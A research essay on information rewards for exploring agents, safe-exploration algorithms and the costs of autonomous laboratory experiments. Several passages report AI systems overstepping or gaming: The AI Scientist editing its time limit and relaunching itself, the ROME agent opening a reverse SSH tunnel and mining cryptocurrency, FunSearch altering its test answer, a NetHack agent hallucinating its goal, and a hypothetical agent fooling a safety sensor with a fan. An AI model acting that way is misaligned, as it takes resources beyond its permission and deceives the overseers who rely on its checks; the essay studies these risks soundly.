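Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested an information reward in a small grid world with walls, lava and ice. Lava kills the agent and ends the episode, and ice makes it slide at random. The agent starts in a corner room and has to pass through a gap between walls and lava to get out. It can then reach a larger area by a short route across ice or a longer one on firm ground.

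They compared five rewards:

- novelty, which is higher for states the agent has seldom visited
- information gain about what the agent's actions do
- empowerment over the agent's next state
- the sum of information gain and empowerment
- the product of information gain and empowerment

The first set of agents kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. Mantiuk and colleagues tested each reward in five runs, and every agent took 10,000 steps. The agent with the information reward discovered the most states, but it often slid into lava and died because it kept trying to learn how it would slide on the ice. The empowerment agent stayed in its starting place and never died.

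The agent trained on the sum of the two rewards had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. It explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had found that it couldn't control its movements there. Mantiuk and colleagues present deaths and discoveries as curves from only five runs, so the ranking of the agents is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

They attribute the deaths to a failure to separate noise from what the agent could learn. But even a reward for exactly the information gained would make ice attractive for a while. Suppose ice sends the agent left or right with a fixed but unknown probability, and the agent starts out treating every probability as equally likely. The first slide gives it 0.28 bits of information. After ten slides, five in each direction, the next gives 0.06 bits, and after a hundred, the next gives 0.007. If the agent knows that firm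 ground always behaves the same way, it learns everything about a step there from one trial. It therefore has more to learn from the ice, but has to risk the lava repeatedly to do so.

The ratio of discoveries to deaths is a suitable measure in a simulation where the agent can start again, but an agent that can die only once should be measured by how much it discovers before it dies.

Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with Dreamer, a system that learns a description of the world from images. Over a million steps, the empowerment agent explored the whole corner room but still couldn't get through the gap. Combining the rewards helped less than it had in the earlier test.

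They also trained Dreamer agents in simpler grids, some predictable and some with walls or balls in random places, then tested them on outside tasks in new grids. Rewarding novelty and information gain prepared the agents best for predictable grids, while rewarding empowerment prepared them best for random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either part alone.

During training, the empowerment agents kept away from obstacles in predictable grids and often stayed in one area. With the same reward, they roamed continuously in random grids, which preserved their influence over what happened next. An agent that seeks control may therefore look cautious in a test where little disturbs it but behave quite differently when other things get in its way.

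### Information rewards and noise

Noise also distracted Dreamer's information-seeking agent. In harmless grids where walls moved at random, it watched the walls and seldom reached the goal. In principle, an information reward shouldn't have this problem, and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats exact information gain as the ideal reward for curiosity. But designers can rarely calculate it exactly for neural networks, so they use approximations.

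*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) tested one of these approximations. The agent's model forms an internal description of the situation before each observation and revises it afterwards. The reward, called hidden state curiosity, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two descriptions. If the model already expects a wall to flicker, a flicker may leave the description unchanged and earn no reward.

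Researchers trained 360 agents of each of six types, with and without noise, to steer a simulated duck through mazes. In one maze, a nearby exit always gave a reward of 1, while a distant exit gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. In the noisy version, the walls near the worse exit changed colour at every step. Agents with a prediction-error reward then chose the better exit significantly less often, and some circled near the changing walls. The noise did not measurably harm agents with hidden state curiosity. In both versions, agents did best when they also had a reward for varying their actions.

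Dreamer's information reward was almost the same quantity, yet it attracted the agent to random movement. The kind of noise may explain the difference. The colour of a wall had no effect on where the duck could go, so its model could ignore it. A moving wall can block the agent's path, so a useful model has to track it, and every unpredictable move then changes the model's description and earns a reward. The moving walls are the more worrying case because real experiments often contain noise that matters to the result. Tinker and colleagues also needed extensive trial and error to find good settings, and they call for research on how those settings affect resistance to noise.

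### Agents rewarded for outcomes

Agents rewarded for outcomes have also made harmful interventions, including on real equipment. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to control a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnets. The agent surprised the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds, but it did so using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor.

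The physicists feared the strategy would eventually break the machine, so they asked the researchers not to use it again. The researchers removed the coils it relied on from the agent's controls and retrained the agent successfully. Human engineers knew not to use the coils this way, but nobody had included the strain in the reward.

Klissarov and colleagues described a case that resembles the delusion box Ring and Orseau imagined. They trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon of the game NetHack. The agent instead stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mould and ate it. This made it hallucinate, so the monsters on its screen kept changing shape. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the game's reward function recorded a success. The researchers were impressed by the agent's 40% success rate until they examined its behaviour.

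FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical programs, also tampered with its test. One of its programs found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier.

Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such behaviour happens but not how often. The tokamak case is the most relevant to physical experiments, and its remedy was simple once an expert had noticed the strain.

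### Language models that took extra resources

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system of language models that proposes machine-learning research ideas, writes and runs experiment code, and writes papers about the results. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Dharna and colleagues, who include one of the system's developers, reproduce an edit that changed the limit from two hours to four.

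In another run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and the number of processes grew until a person had to intervene. It also once used nearly a terabyte of storage by saving a copy of a model after every training update. The developers had placed few restrictions on the code. They recommend running such a system in an isolated container, with limits on storage and internet access.

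Extending the time limit fits the prediction that agents acquire resources that serve their goals, because it would have helped the system finish its experiments. The other two incidents are harder to interpret. The developers describe the relaunching as another attempt to run for longer, but the script crashed, and a careless programmer could make the same mistake. *The AI Scientist* does not report how often any of these events happened.

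A more serious case occurred while developers were using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a language-model agent for software and other computer tasks. According to their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall flagged attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an outside attacker or a misconfigured network, but when they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

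The agent had opened a hidden route from a training server to an outside computer using a reverse SSH tunnel, which can bypass protections against incoming connections. It had also used the developers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which diverted computing power from training and raised costs. Neither action was part of the tasks or needed to complete them. The alerts recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern over time.

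*Let It Flow* calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The records are good evidence that the agent took these actions, but they don't show why. The paper reports no comparison with an agent trained under a different reward, and no evidence that mining or tunnelling helped the agent complete its tasks. If they didn't help, the agent had no instrumental incentive in Carey's sense and may have learned the behaviour some other way. The developers responded by building training tasks with hidden security problems, together with examples of how to complete them safely.

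Current frontier models still sometimes use access that nobody gave them, at rates that vary widely between models and tests.

Neither The AI Scientist nor ROME, which was rewarded for completing tasks, received an information reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four features that traditional definitions of machine curiosity share: the agent has a model that predicts its environment, updates the model as it acts, receives a reward for the improvement, and chooses actions in light of that reward. The two systems' behaviour is therefore relevant to the risks of giving agents tools and goals, but it provides little evidence about what curiosity would add.

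### The experiment that is missing

No test from 2026 seems to have varied the strength of an information reward and measured the size of the interventions agents chose. The earlier experiments don't fill this gap. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid, every step covers one square, so agents couldn't choose a larger intervention. Tinker and colleagues let the duck choose its speed, but they measured which exit it took.

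In the closest work from 2026, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett ask whether agents that maximise common intrinsic rewards gather the best evidence. They imagine a machine whose alarm will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, an agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display. Or it can keep the display on and press buttons that produce random digits and colours according to a rule it already knows.

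Viteri and colleagues prove that agents maximising certain rewards for novelty, surprise or empowerment choose the display over the inspection, because it gives them variety or control even though it teaches them nothing about the alarm. Rewarding some versions of information gain can also favour a less informative policy. Rewarding the undiscounted total avoids this if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them a nonzero probability. These results apply to perfect maximisers, and they compare the evidence that agents collect, not the force they use to get it.

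The heater model shows what a direct test could look for. With the penalty for a turn of x notches still at 0.125x² and a weight of w on the information reward, the best choice is x² = 4w − 1, provided that w is more than a quarter:

| Weight on information w | Best intervention x | Harm relative to w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 13 |

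Researchers could train agents at each weight in a simulator and compare their choices with these figures. They could also add a door that the agent can lock to reduce the noise, and record how often the agent locks it. If trained agents turned the dial no further at a weight of ten than at a weight of one, that would be evidence against the prediction, at least for that training method.

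## How well safe-exploration methods work in tests

An agent rewarded for running experiments, like a robot that must learn a task without crashing, needs evidence about actions it hasn't tried, and trying them may do harm. Safe-exploration researchers have built algorithms for this problem and tested some of them on real machines. Most of these algorithms collect information only to help with a task, so they can stop exploring once they have enough to do it well. An agent with an information reward has an incentive to keep exploring until nothing is left to learn, even about actions that no task would need.

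### Growing a safe set

SafeOpt, introduced in 2015, started a family of algorithms that aim for no unsafe trials at all, according to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021). It keeps a "safe set", which contains the settings that current evidence shows to be within the safety limit, and enlarges it by repeating a few steps:

1. Start from at least one setting that somebody already knows to be safe.
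2. Use the measurements so far, plus an assumption about how fast safety can change, to work out the worst plausible safety margin at every other setting.
3. Test a setting inside the safe set. The candidates are settings that might enlarge the set and settings that might perform best, and the algorithm picks the one it is least certain about.
4. Add every setting whose worst plausible margin is now zero or more, and return to step 2.

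Suppose an agent wants to turn up a heater without scorching the wall. At the starting position, x = 0, it measures a safety margin of 1.0, and a margin below zero means damage. The designer assumes that the margin changes by at most 0.5 per notch. Mathematicians call such a maximum slope a Lipschitz constant and write it as L. The margin g at any higher setting is then at least

$$g(x)\;\ge\;g(0)-L\,x\;=\;1.0-0.5\,x$$

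which stays at or above zero up to x = 2. The agent can now test any setting up to 2. If the margin really falls by only 0.25 per notch, the dial is safe up to 4, and testing the edge of the safe set each time gives this sequence:

| Setting tested | Margin measured | Safe set now reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.125 | 3.75 |

Each test covers half of the remaining distance, so six tests bring the safe set to within 0.1 of the true limit. A more cautious designer who assumed a maximum slope of 1 would need 13 tests, and one who assumed 2 would need 28.

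Noise slows the safe set's growth further, because the algorithm has to use the lower end of each measurement's error bar. With an error of ±0.1, the set stops growing at 3.6. Repeating the measurements until the error is ±0.05 moves the edge to 3.8, but halving the error takes about four times as many readings. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, for a version of SafeOpt used in robotics, a finite number of tests always enlarges the set if the chosen accuracy allows any growth.

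The serious danger is a slope limit that is too low. If the margin really falls by 1 per notch, only settings up to x = 1 are safe, but the agent has already certified everything up to 2, where the true margin is −1.0. The agent is also likely to go straight to x = 2, because it has the most to learn there. Under the assumed slope, the margin at x = 2 could be anywhere from 0 to 2.0, while at x = 1 it could only be between 0.5 and 1.5. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set and counts this as an advantage because it makes exploration efficient. But rewarding information therefore sends the agent where a wrong assumption does the most damage. A test at x = 1 would have exposed the mistake without harming the wall, because it would have found a margin of 0, which is impossible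 under the assumed slope.

The quadrotor version of SafeOpt relies on a Gaussian process instead of a slope limit. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives every untested setting an estimate and an error bar. The designer still has to specify how smooth the safety function is, and no smooth curve can correctly describe a dial that blows a fuse only at nine.

How often an agent samples near the edge of the known safe set depends on what information it is designed to gather. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) considers an algorithm that gathers information only about which settings are safe. It would keep sampling near the edge until the set stopped growing, then measure the edge ever more precisely before turning to the inside. An algorithm that gathers information only about the best setting may stop enlarging the set too early and never find the best safe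 setting. The paper's method alternates between gathering the two kinds of information.

SafeOpt can jump to any setting it has certified, but a robot has to pass through the states in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires that the agent can reach each new state safely and get back again, which makes the safe set a small ergodic environment. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep this requirement but replace the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations, with an estimator whose updates take the same time however much data it has. In tests on simulated grids and recorded Martian terrain, their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as the older method, without a violation, though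 it still needs a known slope limit.

### An information reward inside a safety limit

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, came close to testing an information reward with a safety limit attached. Their agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. In the first stage of training, its only reward is the model's uncertainty:

$$r_n(s,a)=\lVert\sigma_{n-1}(s,a)\rVert$$

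Here σ measures the model's uncertainty, after n − 1 episodes, about the result of taking action a in state s. It includes only uncertainty that more data could remove, not random noise. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to an ordinary task reward.

Each unsafe event adds to a score, such as 1 for each collision, and the expected total for an episode must not exceed a limit d. Since the agent doesn't know exactly how its surroundings behave, it uses only policies that stay within the limit under every model consistent with its data. As the data rule out more models, more policies meet this requirement.

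As and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses in advance, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the agent eventually comes close to the best policy it could have reached safely. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, bell-curve noise, a known cost function, reliable error bars and at least one policy that is safe from the start. The number of episodes required grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

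In practice, far fewer episodes were enough for simple problems. In tests by As and colleagues, the algorithm ran for ten episodes on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated pendulum with a limit on its swing speed. It stayed within the safety limits while learning. The researchers compared it with OPAX, which seeks information without a safety limit, and with a version of their own algorithm that used the model's average prediction instead of the worst case. Both broke the limits. OPAX and the safe agent both explored the pendulum's range of motion well, but OPAX swung it too fast. The safe agent's caution somewhat reduced its performance on the task afterwards.

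This is direct evidence that an information-seeking agent will cross a limit that isn't part of its objective, and that imposing a limit can restrain the agent without stopping it from learning. But the tests were toy problems in which a single number measured all the harm.

The larger tests used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The agent worked from camera images. An untrained neural network can't tell safe actions from unsafe ones, so As and colleagues gave every method a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety violations didn't count. Training ran for 5 million steps. On a real robot that acts 60 times a second, the warm-up would take 56 minutes and all of training about 23 hours, not counting resets after each episode.

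After the warm-up, the agent committed far fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, though it scored slightly lower than one of them, LAMBDA, on the tasks. In three tasks that As and colleagues made harder by giving a reward only near the goal, the agent broke its limit once and did much better than a version that pursued the task reward alone. Seeking information therefore also helped it do the tasks.

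In these tests, a robot could enter hazards and still stay "within the limit", which was an average of 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. If each unsafe step adds 1 unit, a robot could spend 2.5% of episodes entirely inside a hazard, avoid hazards in the rest, and still meet the limit. Over the 4,800 episodes after the warm-up, the limit allowed a total of 120,000 units. The proof doesn't cover the camera-based version, because As and colleagues set its level of caution by tuning.

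### Falling back on a cautious policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a safe but poorly performing policy built from a simulator or old recordings. Before each action, the agent adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then handed control to the safe policy. If the total reaches a set limit, the safe policy takes over immediately.

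Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already used 10. If a new manoeuvre is forecast to use 12, the total is 22 and the agent may try it. If the forecast is 16, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes over. The forecast includes an extra amount for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent's model improves, so the agent can try more manoeuvres over time.

The agent practises in a simulator built from its learned model. Its reward combines the task reward with a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. A practice run ends whenever the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore gains by finding better behaviour that doesn't make the cautious policy step in.

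Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, again with a probability chosen in advance. They also prove a limit on the total reward lost during learning, whereas the theorem for ActSafe covers only the final policy. Apart from a factor for the complexity of the problem, this limit grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes lower the limit on the average loss per episode tenfold.

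Much depends on the cautious policy. Like a mentor, it must already be able to avoid disaster, but nobody has to be present to answer questions. The proof requires it to be safe from the usual starting points under every plausible model. It must also lead to no more future harm than the best policy would from any state, including states that only the exploring agent would reach. A policy that drives slowly and carefully may not meet this second condition, because it may never have had to recover from a skid at high speed.

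In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy under slightly wrong physics, then let the agent learn under the correct physics. They compared it with SAILR, which also uses a backup policy, and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. Their agent stayed within its budget on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. They also made a cautious policy from 2 million recorded steps of a Safety-Gym task, and the agent again improved on it without exceeding the budget.

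The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled racing car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car chose an action 60 times a second, and its motors and the cameras tracking it responded with a delay. It started with a cautious policy from a physics simulator. By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as that policy, and across five repetitions its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. This supports the claim that a machine can keep learning safely after it leaves the simulator. It is weaker evidence for the value of the information bonus, since the car improved under the combined reward.

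### Checking every sampled model

Finding the worst plausible model is usually too hard to compute, so practical algorithms approximate it. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a limited number of models at random and allow only policies that meet a slightly tightened safety limit in all of them. As data arrive, the algorithm adjusts each sampled model to agree with the current error bars.

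This is safe if at least one sample is close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues give a formula for how many samples make that likely, and the number grows exponentially with how many numbers describe the state. Suppose a random sample has a 5% chance of being close enough on each of those numbers. A 95% chance of at least one good sample then requires 59 samples for one number, about 1,200 for two and about 480,000 for four. In their test with a real car, the agent observed 45 numbers, which would require roughly 10⁵⁹ samples. They describe the formula as a worst case and report that far fewer samples work in practice. For the car they used a group of neural networks instead, so its safety record is an experimental result and doesn't follow from the theorem.

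The algorithm maximises the task reward, with no added reward for information, but it must choose a policy along which the model's total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the best policy for the task is already informative enough, this requirement has no effect. Exploration ends once no safe policy meets the threshold.

Requiring the agent to learn a minimum amount from each trial removes one incentive for large interventions. In the heater model, an agent that must learn at least 1 bit and is penalized for harm will turn the dial by 1.7 notches, the smallest turn that yields 1 bit, even if the designer has set the penalty ten times too low. With an information reward, the same mistake led to a turn of 6.2 notches and 13 times the harm. However, the requirement forces the agent to experiment even when the information isn't worth the damage, unless the safety limit forbids it.

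On the simulated pendulum and cart, the algorithm stayed within its limits in every episode and performed almost as well as possible. On the pendulum, the algorithm also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring. A version of the algorithm that checked only the average model broke the limits on both tasks.

The real car had to drive around tyres to a goal, starting from a policy learned from recordings of real driving. Safety was measured by the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres. Over three repetitions, the car improved on its starting policy and kept this loss within its limit, while a version that relied on the average of its estimates of the loss lost more energy. All three projects suggest that an agent that plans for its model's errors breaks fewer limits than one that relies on its best guess.

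### How the model and the safe set limit each other

An agent can collect data only where it is safe to act, and it needs a good enough model to show that an action is safe. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study where the cycle of collecting data and improving the model ends. Their safe set, the "feasible zone", contains each combination of state and action from which the agent can avoid violations forever, whichever plausible model is true.

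Yang and colleagues' algorithm computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, then uses data from inside that zone to discard predictions that are wrong there or would require too steep a slope outside it. It repeats these steps until neither the zone nor the model can improve the other. They prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. They also prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it provide information about what lies outside, which is why every method here needs an assumption like a slope limit.

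They tested the algorithm on a simulated object that the agent pushes back and forth along a line. The true maximum slope was 1.73, and they varied the value that the algorithm assumed:

| Assumed maximum slope | Rounds before it stopped | Share of the true feasible zone explored |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Raising the assumed slope from 1.90 to 2.00 cut the explored share from everything to almost nothing. The heater example shows how a small change might do this. Suppose the dial moves only in whole notches and the true margin falls by 0.25 per notch. With an assumed slope of 0.5, the agent reaches notch 3. With an assumed slope of 1, it stops at notch 1, because the margin there is 0.75, which is too small to certify notch 2. With an assumed slope of 2, it can't leave the starting position.

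Initial knowledge mattered as much. In the same task, the algorithm began with an exact model of a small region around the resting position. When Yang and colleagues halved that region, the share of the feasible zone that the algorithm explored fell from 100% to 0.44%. On a pendulum, it explored 52%, or 10% when the initial model was somewhat less certain. On a simulated unicycle steering around an obstacle, it explored about 96%. It caused no violations in any of these tasks, but access to only 1% of the feasible zone may be useless for an experiment.

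Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a slope limit that is too high and lowering it until the algorithm explores a reasonable area, without going below the true value. But the designer gets no warning when the limit drops below the true value, because exploration keeps getting easier. They also describe estimating the limit from the steepest changes in existing data, but those data come mostly from places already known to be safe, and the slope may be steeper elsewhere.

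When the safe set stops growing, an agent rewarded for gaining information stops earning that reward, even though much is still unknown. Halting exploration there protects the surroundings as long as the limit is fixed, but it also gives the agent a reason to get the limit relaxed, if it can influence the people or software that set it.

### Starting again after every trial

The racing cars could start each run from a fresh position, which often meant that somebody had to move them. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both name learning without resets as an unsolved problem. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, treat the ability to reset as something the agent must also learn. The agent's goal is to learn how a randomly disturbed system responds to different controls. Each time, it tests the control it is least certain about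 among those that will probably keep the system safe and leave it in a state from which a reset is possible.

The method needs at least one control known to be safe and one known to allow a reset. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-dimensional system. They also discuss a harder case, batch chemical reactors, which operators can often reset only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. An agent studying such a reactor would have to stop most experiments before the later reactions, which may be the ones it has most to learn about.

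Their safety limit applies to each moment separately. With a 1% limit, a control is allowed if at most 1% of runs are unsafe at any given moment. If each of 100 moments independently had a 1% chance of being unsafe, about 63% of runs would include at least one unsafe moment. A per-moment limit may be acceptable for a drone that briefly drifts out of its lane, but for a reaction that can explode, the limit has to cover the whole run.

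### Harm that the safety limit doesn't count

Like a penalty for harm, these safety limits cover only what the designer has listed. The theory behind ActSafe assumes that the agent knows the cost function exactly. Wendl and colleagues' practical version learns the function from recorded costs, but somebody still has to decide which costs to record. A car whose only cost is energy lost in collisions with tyres can run over a cable or frighten a bystander without penalty, just as the tokamak agent could strain its reactor. More data wouldn't fix this, because the agent would learn to predict only the quantities that the designers measure.

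Delay causes a similar gap. ActSafe and the sampling-based method count damage only if it appears before the episode ends. Wendl and colleagues give later damage less weight. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, damage that appears 500 steps later, or about eight seconds for the car, gets only 0.7% of its full weight. The methods also assume that every episode begins under the same conditions. If each trial dries out the wall behind a heater a little more, 299 harmless trials will strengthen the evidence that the heater setting is safe, even though the wall may catch fire on the 300th.

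An agent might also change the safety measurement. Suppose the true margin in the dial example falls by 0.25 per notch, so that settings up to 4 are safe, and the agent can point a fan at the wall sensor. At x = 2 the true margin is 0.5, but the cooled sensor shows 1.5. This reading is consistent with the assumed slope, so the algorithm accepts it and extends the safe set to x = 5, where the wall scorches. A larger safe set contains more informative experiments, so an information reward gives the agent a reason to influence the sensor (an instrumental control incentive). A thermal cut-out would still protect the wall if it had its own sensor out of the fan's reach.

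The pendulums, simulated robots and racing cars could not interfere in a comparable way with the instruments that measured their safety, so their good records are no evidence about this risk. A simple test would be to add the fan to a simulated heater, with the fan cooling the sensor but not the wall, and record whether agents use the fan more often as the weight on the information reward increases.

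## What real-world experiments have cost

Robotics has the longest record of learning by physical trial. In 2018, Google researchers used a method called QT-Opt to train robot arms to pick up objects, rewarding each successful grasp. Seven arms made more than 580,000 attempts over four months, which Google estimated at about 800 robot hours. The system then succeeded in 96% of its attempts to pick up new objects. Failed grasps had minor consequences, because the object stayed in its bin and the arm could try again.

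With newer methods, robots learn a task on real hardware in hours. Jianlan Luo, Sergey Levine and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described one such method, HIL-SERL, in Science Robotics in 2025. Their robots learned jobs such as seating a memory module in a motherboard, typically after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. But they learned each job separately, starting from human demonstrations, and a person stood by to correct them. The racing cars in the 2026 safe-exploration tests also had a head start, from a simulator or from recorded driving. These methods therefore save robot hours partly by using other resources, such as human labour.

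These methods all reward task success, so their trial counts are a poor guide to how many trials a reward for information would lead to.

### Experiments as the reward

Periodic Labs, a start-up with a laboratory in Menlo Park, California, plans to train language models on the results of physical experiments. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company calls autonomous laboratories "central to our strategy". Its stated reasons include that each experiment can produce gigabytes of data and that failed experiments provide negative results, which researchers seldom publish.

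Fedus has said that experiment "becomes our reward function for our agents", according to *Periodic Labs*, a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. In the planned loop, a model reads the literature and runs simulations to narrow down the candidate materials. Robots then mix and heat powders to make the most promising ones, and the model learns from the measurements. The founders chose powder synthesis partly because it is cheap to automate. Cubuk compares the dexterity it requires to that of coffee-making robots in airports.

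The company could reward the model for outcomes, such as a better superconductor, or for correct predictions. A failed synthesis would earn nothing under an outcome reward, but it could earn full marks under a prediction reward if the model had predicted the failure.

Periodic announced a $300 million seed round on September 30, 2025, according to its lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2025). Contrary Research says the company was reportedly in talks in March 2026 to raise another $500 million, though nobody had confirmed that round by June. Periodic does not appear to have published how many experiments it runs or what each costs, so outsiders can't work out how many rewarded trials this money will buy.

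Interpreting the results soon became a bottleneck. In a podcast interview covered by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus said that even a small laboratory quickly produced more data than Periodic's scientists could understand. In September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which has about a trillion parameters and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. Analysts use these patterns, which record how a powder scatters X-rays, to infer which crystals the powder contains. Periodic says that Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built.

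The reward is accurate only if the analyst correctly identifies what came out of the furnace. If a model misreads the pattern and its reading determines the reward, training will reinforce the mistake. The venture capital firm a16z, which led the seed round, claims in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that anyone who predicts a material's properties and then makes it will know "definitively" whether the prediction was right. That is true only if the material was identified correctly, and Fedus himself says that two research groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions.

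### Thousands of recipes for one protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have published more detailed figures. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a project on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using DNA and the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. The team asked GPT-5 to lower the cost per gram of one fluorescent test protein.

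GPT-5 designed plates of tiny wells, each plate holding four copies of 78 different mixtures. Software checked that every design used permitted ingredients and volumes. Robots then mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
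| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, the best published recipe, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide by human experts for selecting designs |

The published totals differ. The six rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures, but the preprint gives 29,527 mixtures for the same plates. Elsewhere it gives 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses those larger figures. The work took six months.

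The cheapest recipe produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, with a 27% higher yield. Costs and yields improved sharply in round 4, when GPT-5 received new tools and the record-holding recipe, and the staff had improved two of the main ingredients. The project therefore can't show how much of the 40% saving came from GPT-5's choice of experiments.

The result may also be narrow. When Smith and colleagues used one of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six reached levels visible in a standard gel test. The $422 recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the wells the robots used for screening. Staff had to retest the leading candidates in tubes by hand.

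The $422 is the price of the protein, not of the experiments, and neither publication appears to give a total for those. The ingredients for the experiments can be roughly estimated at $5,000. The project used about three litres of reaction mixture (480 plates, with 312 test wells per plate and 20 microlitres per well), and the previous record-holding recipe cost $1,676 a litre. The project's early mixtures probably cost more per litre, and the estimate leaves out plates, pipette tips, robots, staff and the use of GPT-5.

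Whether the project paid for itself depends on how much protein people make with the new recipe, which saves $276 a gram. If the whole project had cost $1 million, users would have to make about 3.6 kilograms of protein to recover the money. That would take roughly 1,200 litres of reaction mixture.

Some of the most valuable work reduced noise. In the first round, copies of the same mixture differed by more than 40% on some plates, a problem recorded in GPT-5's notes. Ginkgo's staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Going from 40% to 17% reduces the number of copies needed for a given precision by a factor of about 5.5. This is a harmless case of the incentive to control the surroundings, in which people decided what to change.

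After the robots had run the plates, Ginkgo's staff found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required volume of a buffer solution to make room for more of the other ingredients. The staff then added a check to the software. The override resembles The AI Scientist's attempt to extend its own time limit. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only two sugars. Each error wasted one plate. GPT-5 could choose only from listed ingredients, and the staff wrote all the instructions for the robots.

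In this project, GPT-5 was given the results to read and did not learn from a reward. But Smith and colleagues say the almost 150,000 data points would be enough to support reinforcement learning. QT-Opt used about four times that number of grasp attempts.

### Checking what the robots made

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, makes new materials by mixing and heating powders, as Periodic plans to do. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) lists three robotic arms and eight furnaces, which together tested 100 to 200 samples a day. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the laboratory was working at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher.

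The automated laboratory still needs people at night, and a count of samples per day leaves out their work. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container can stop the experiments, and the robots can't always restart them. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

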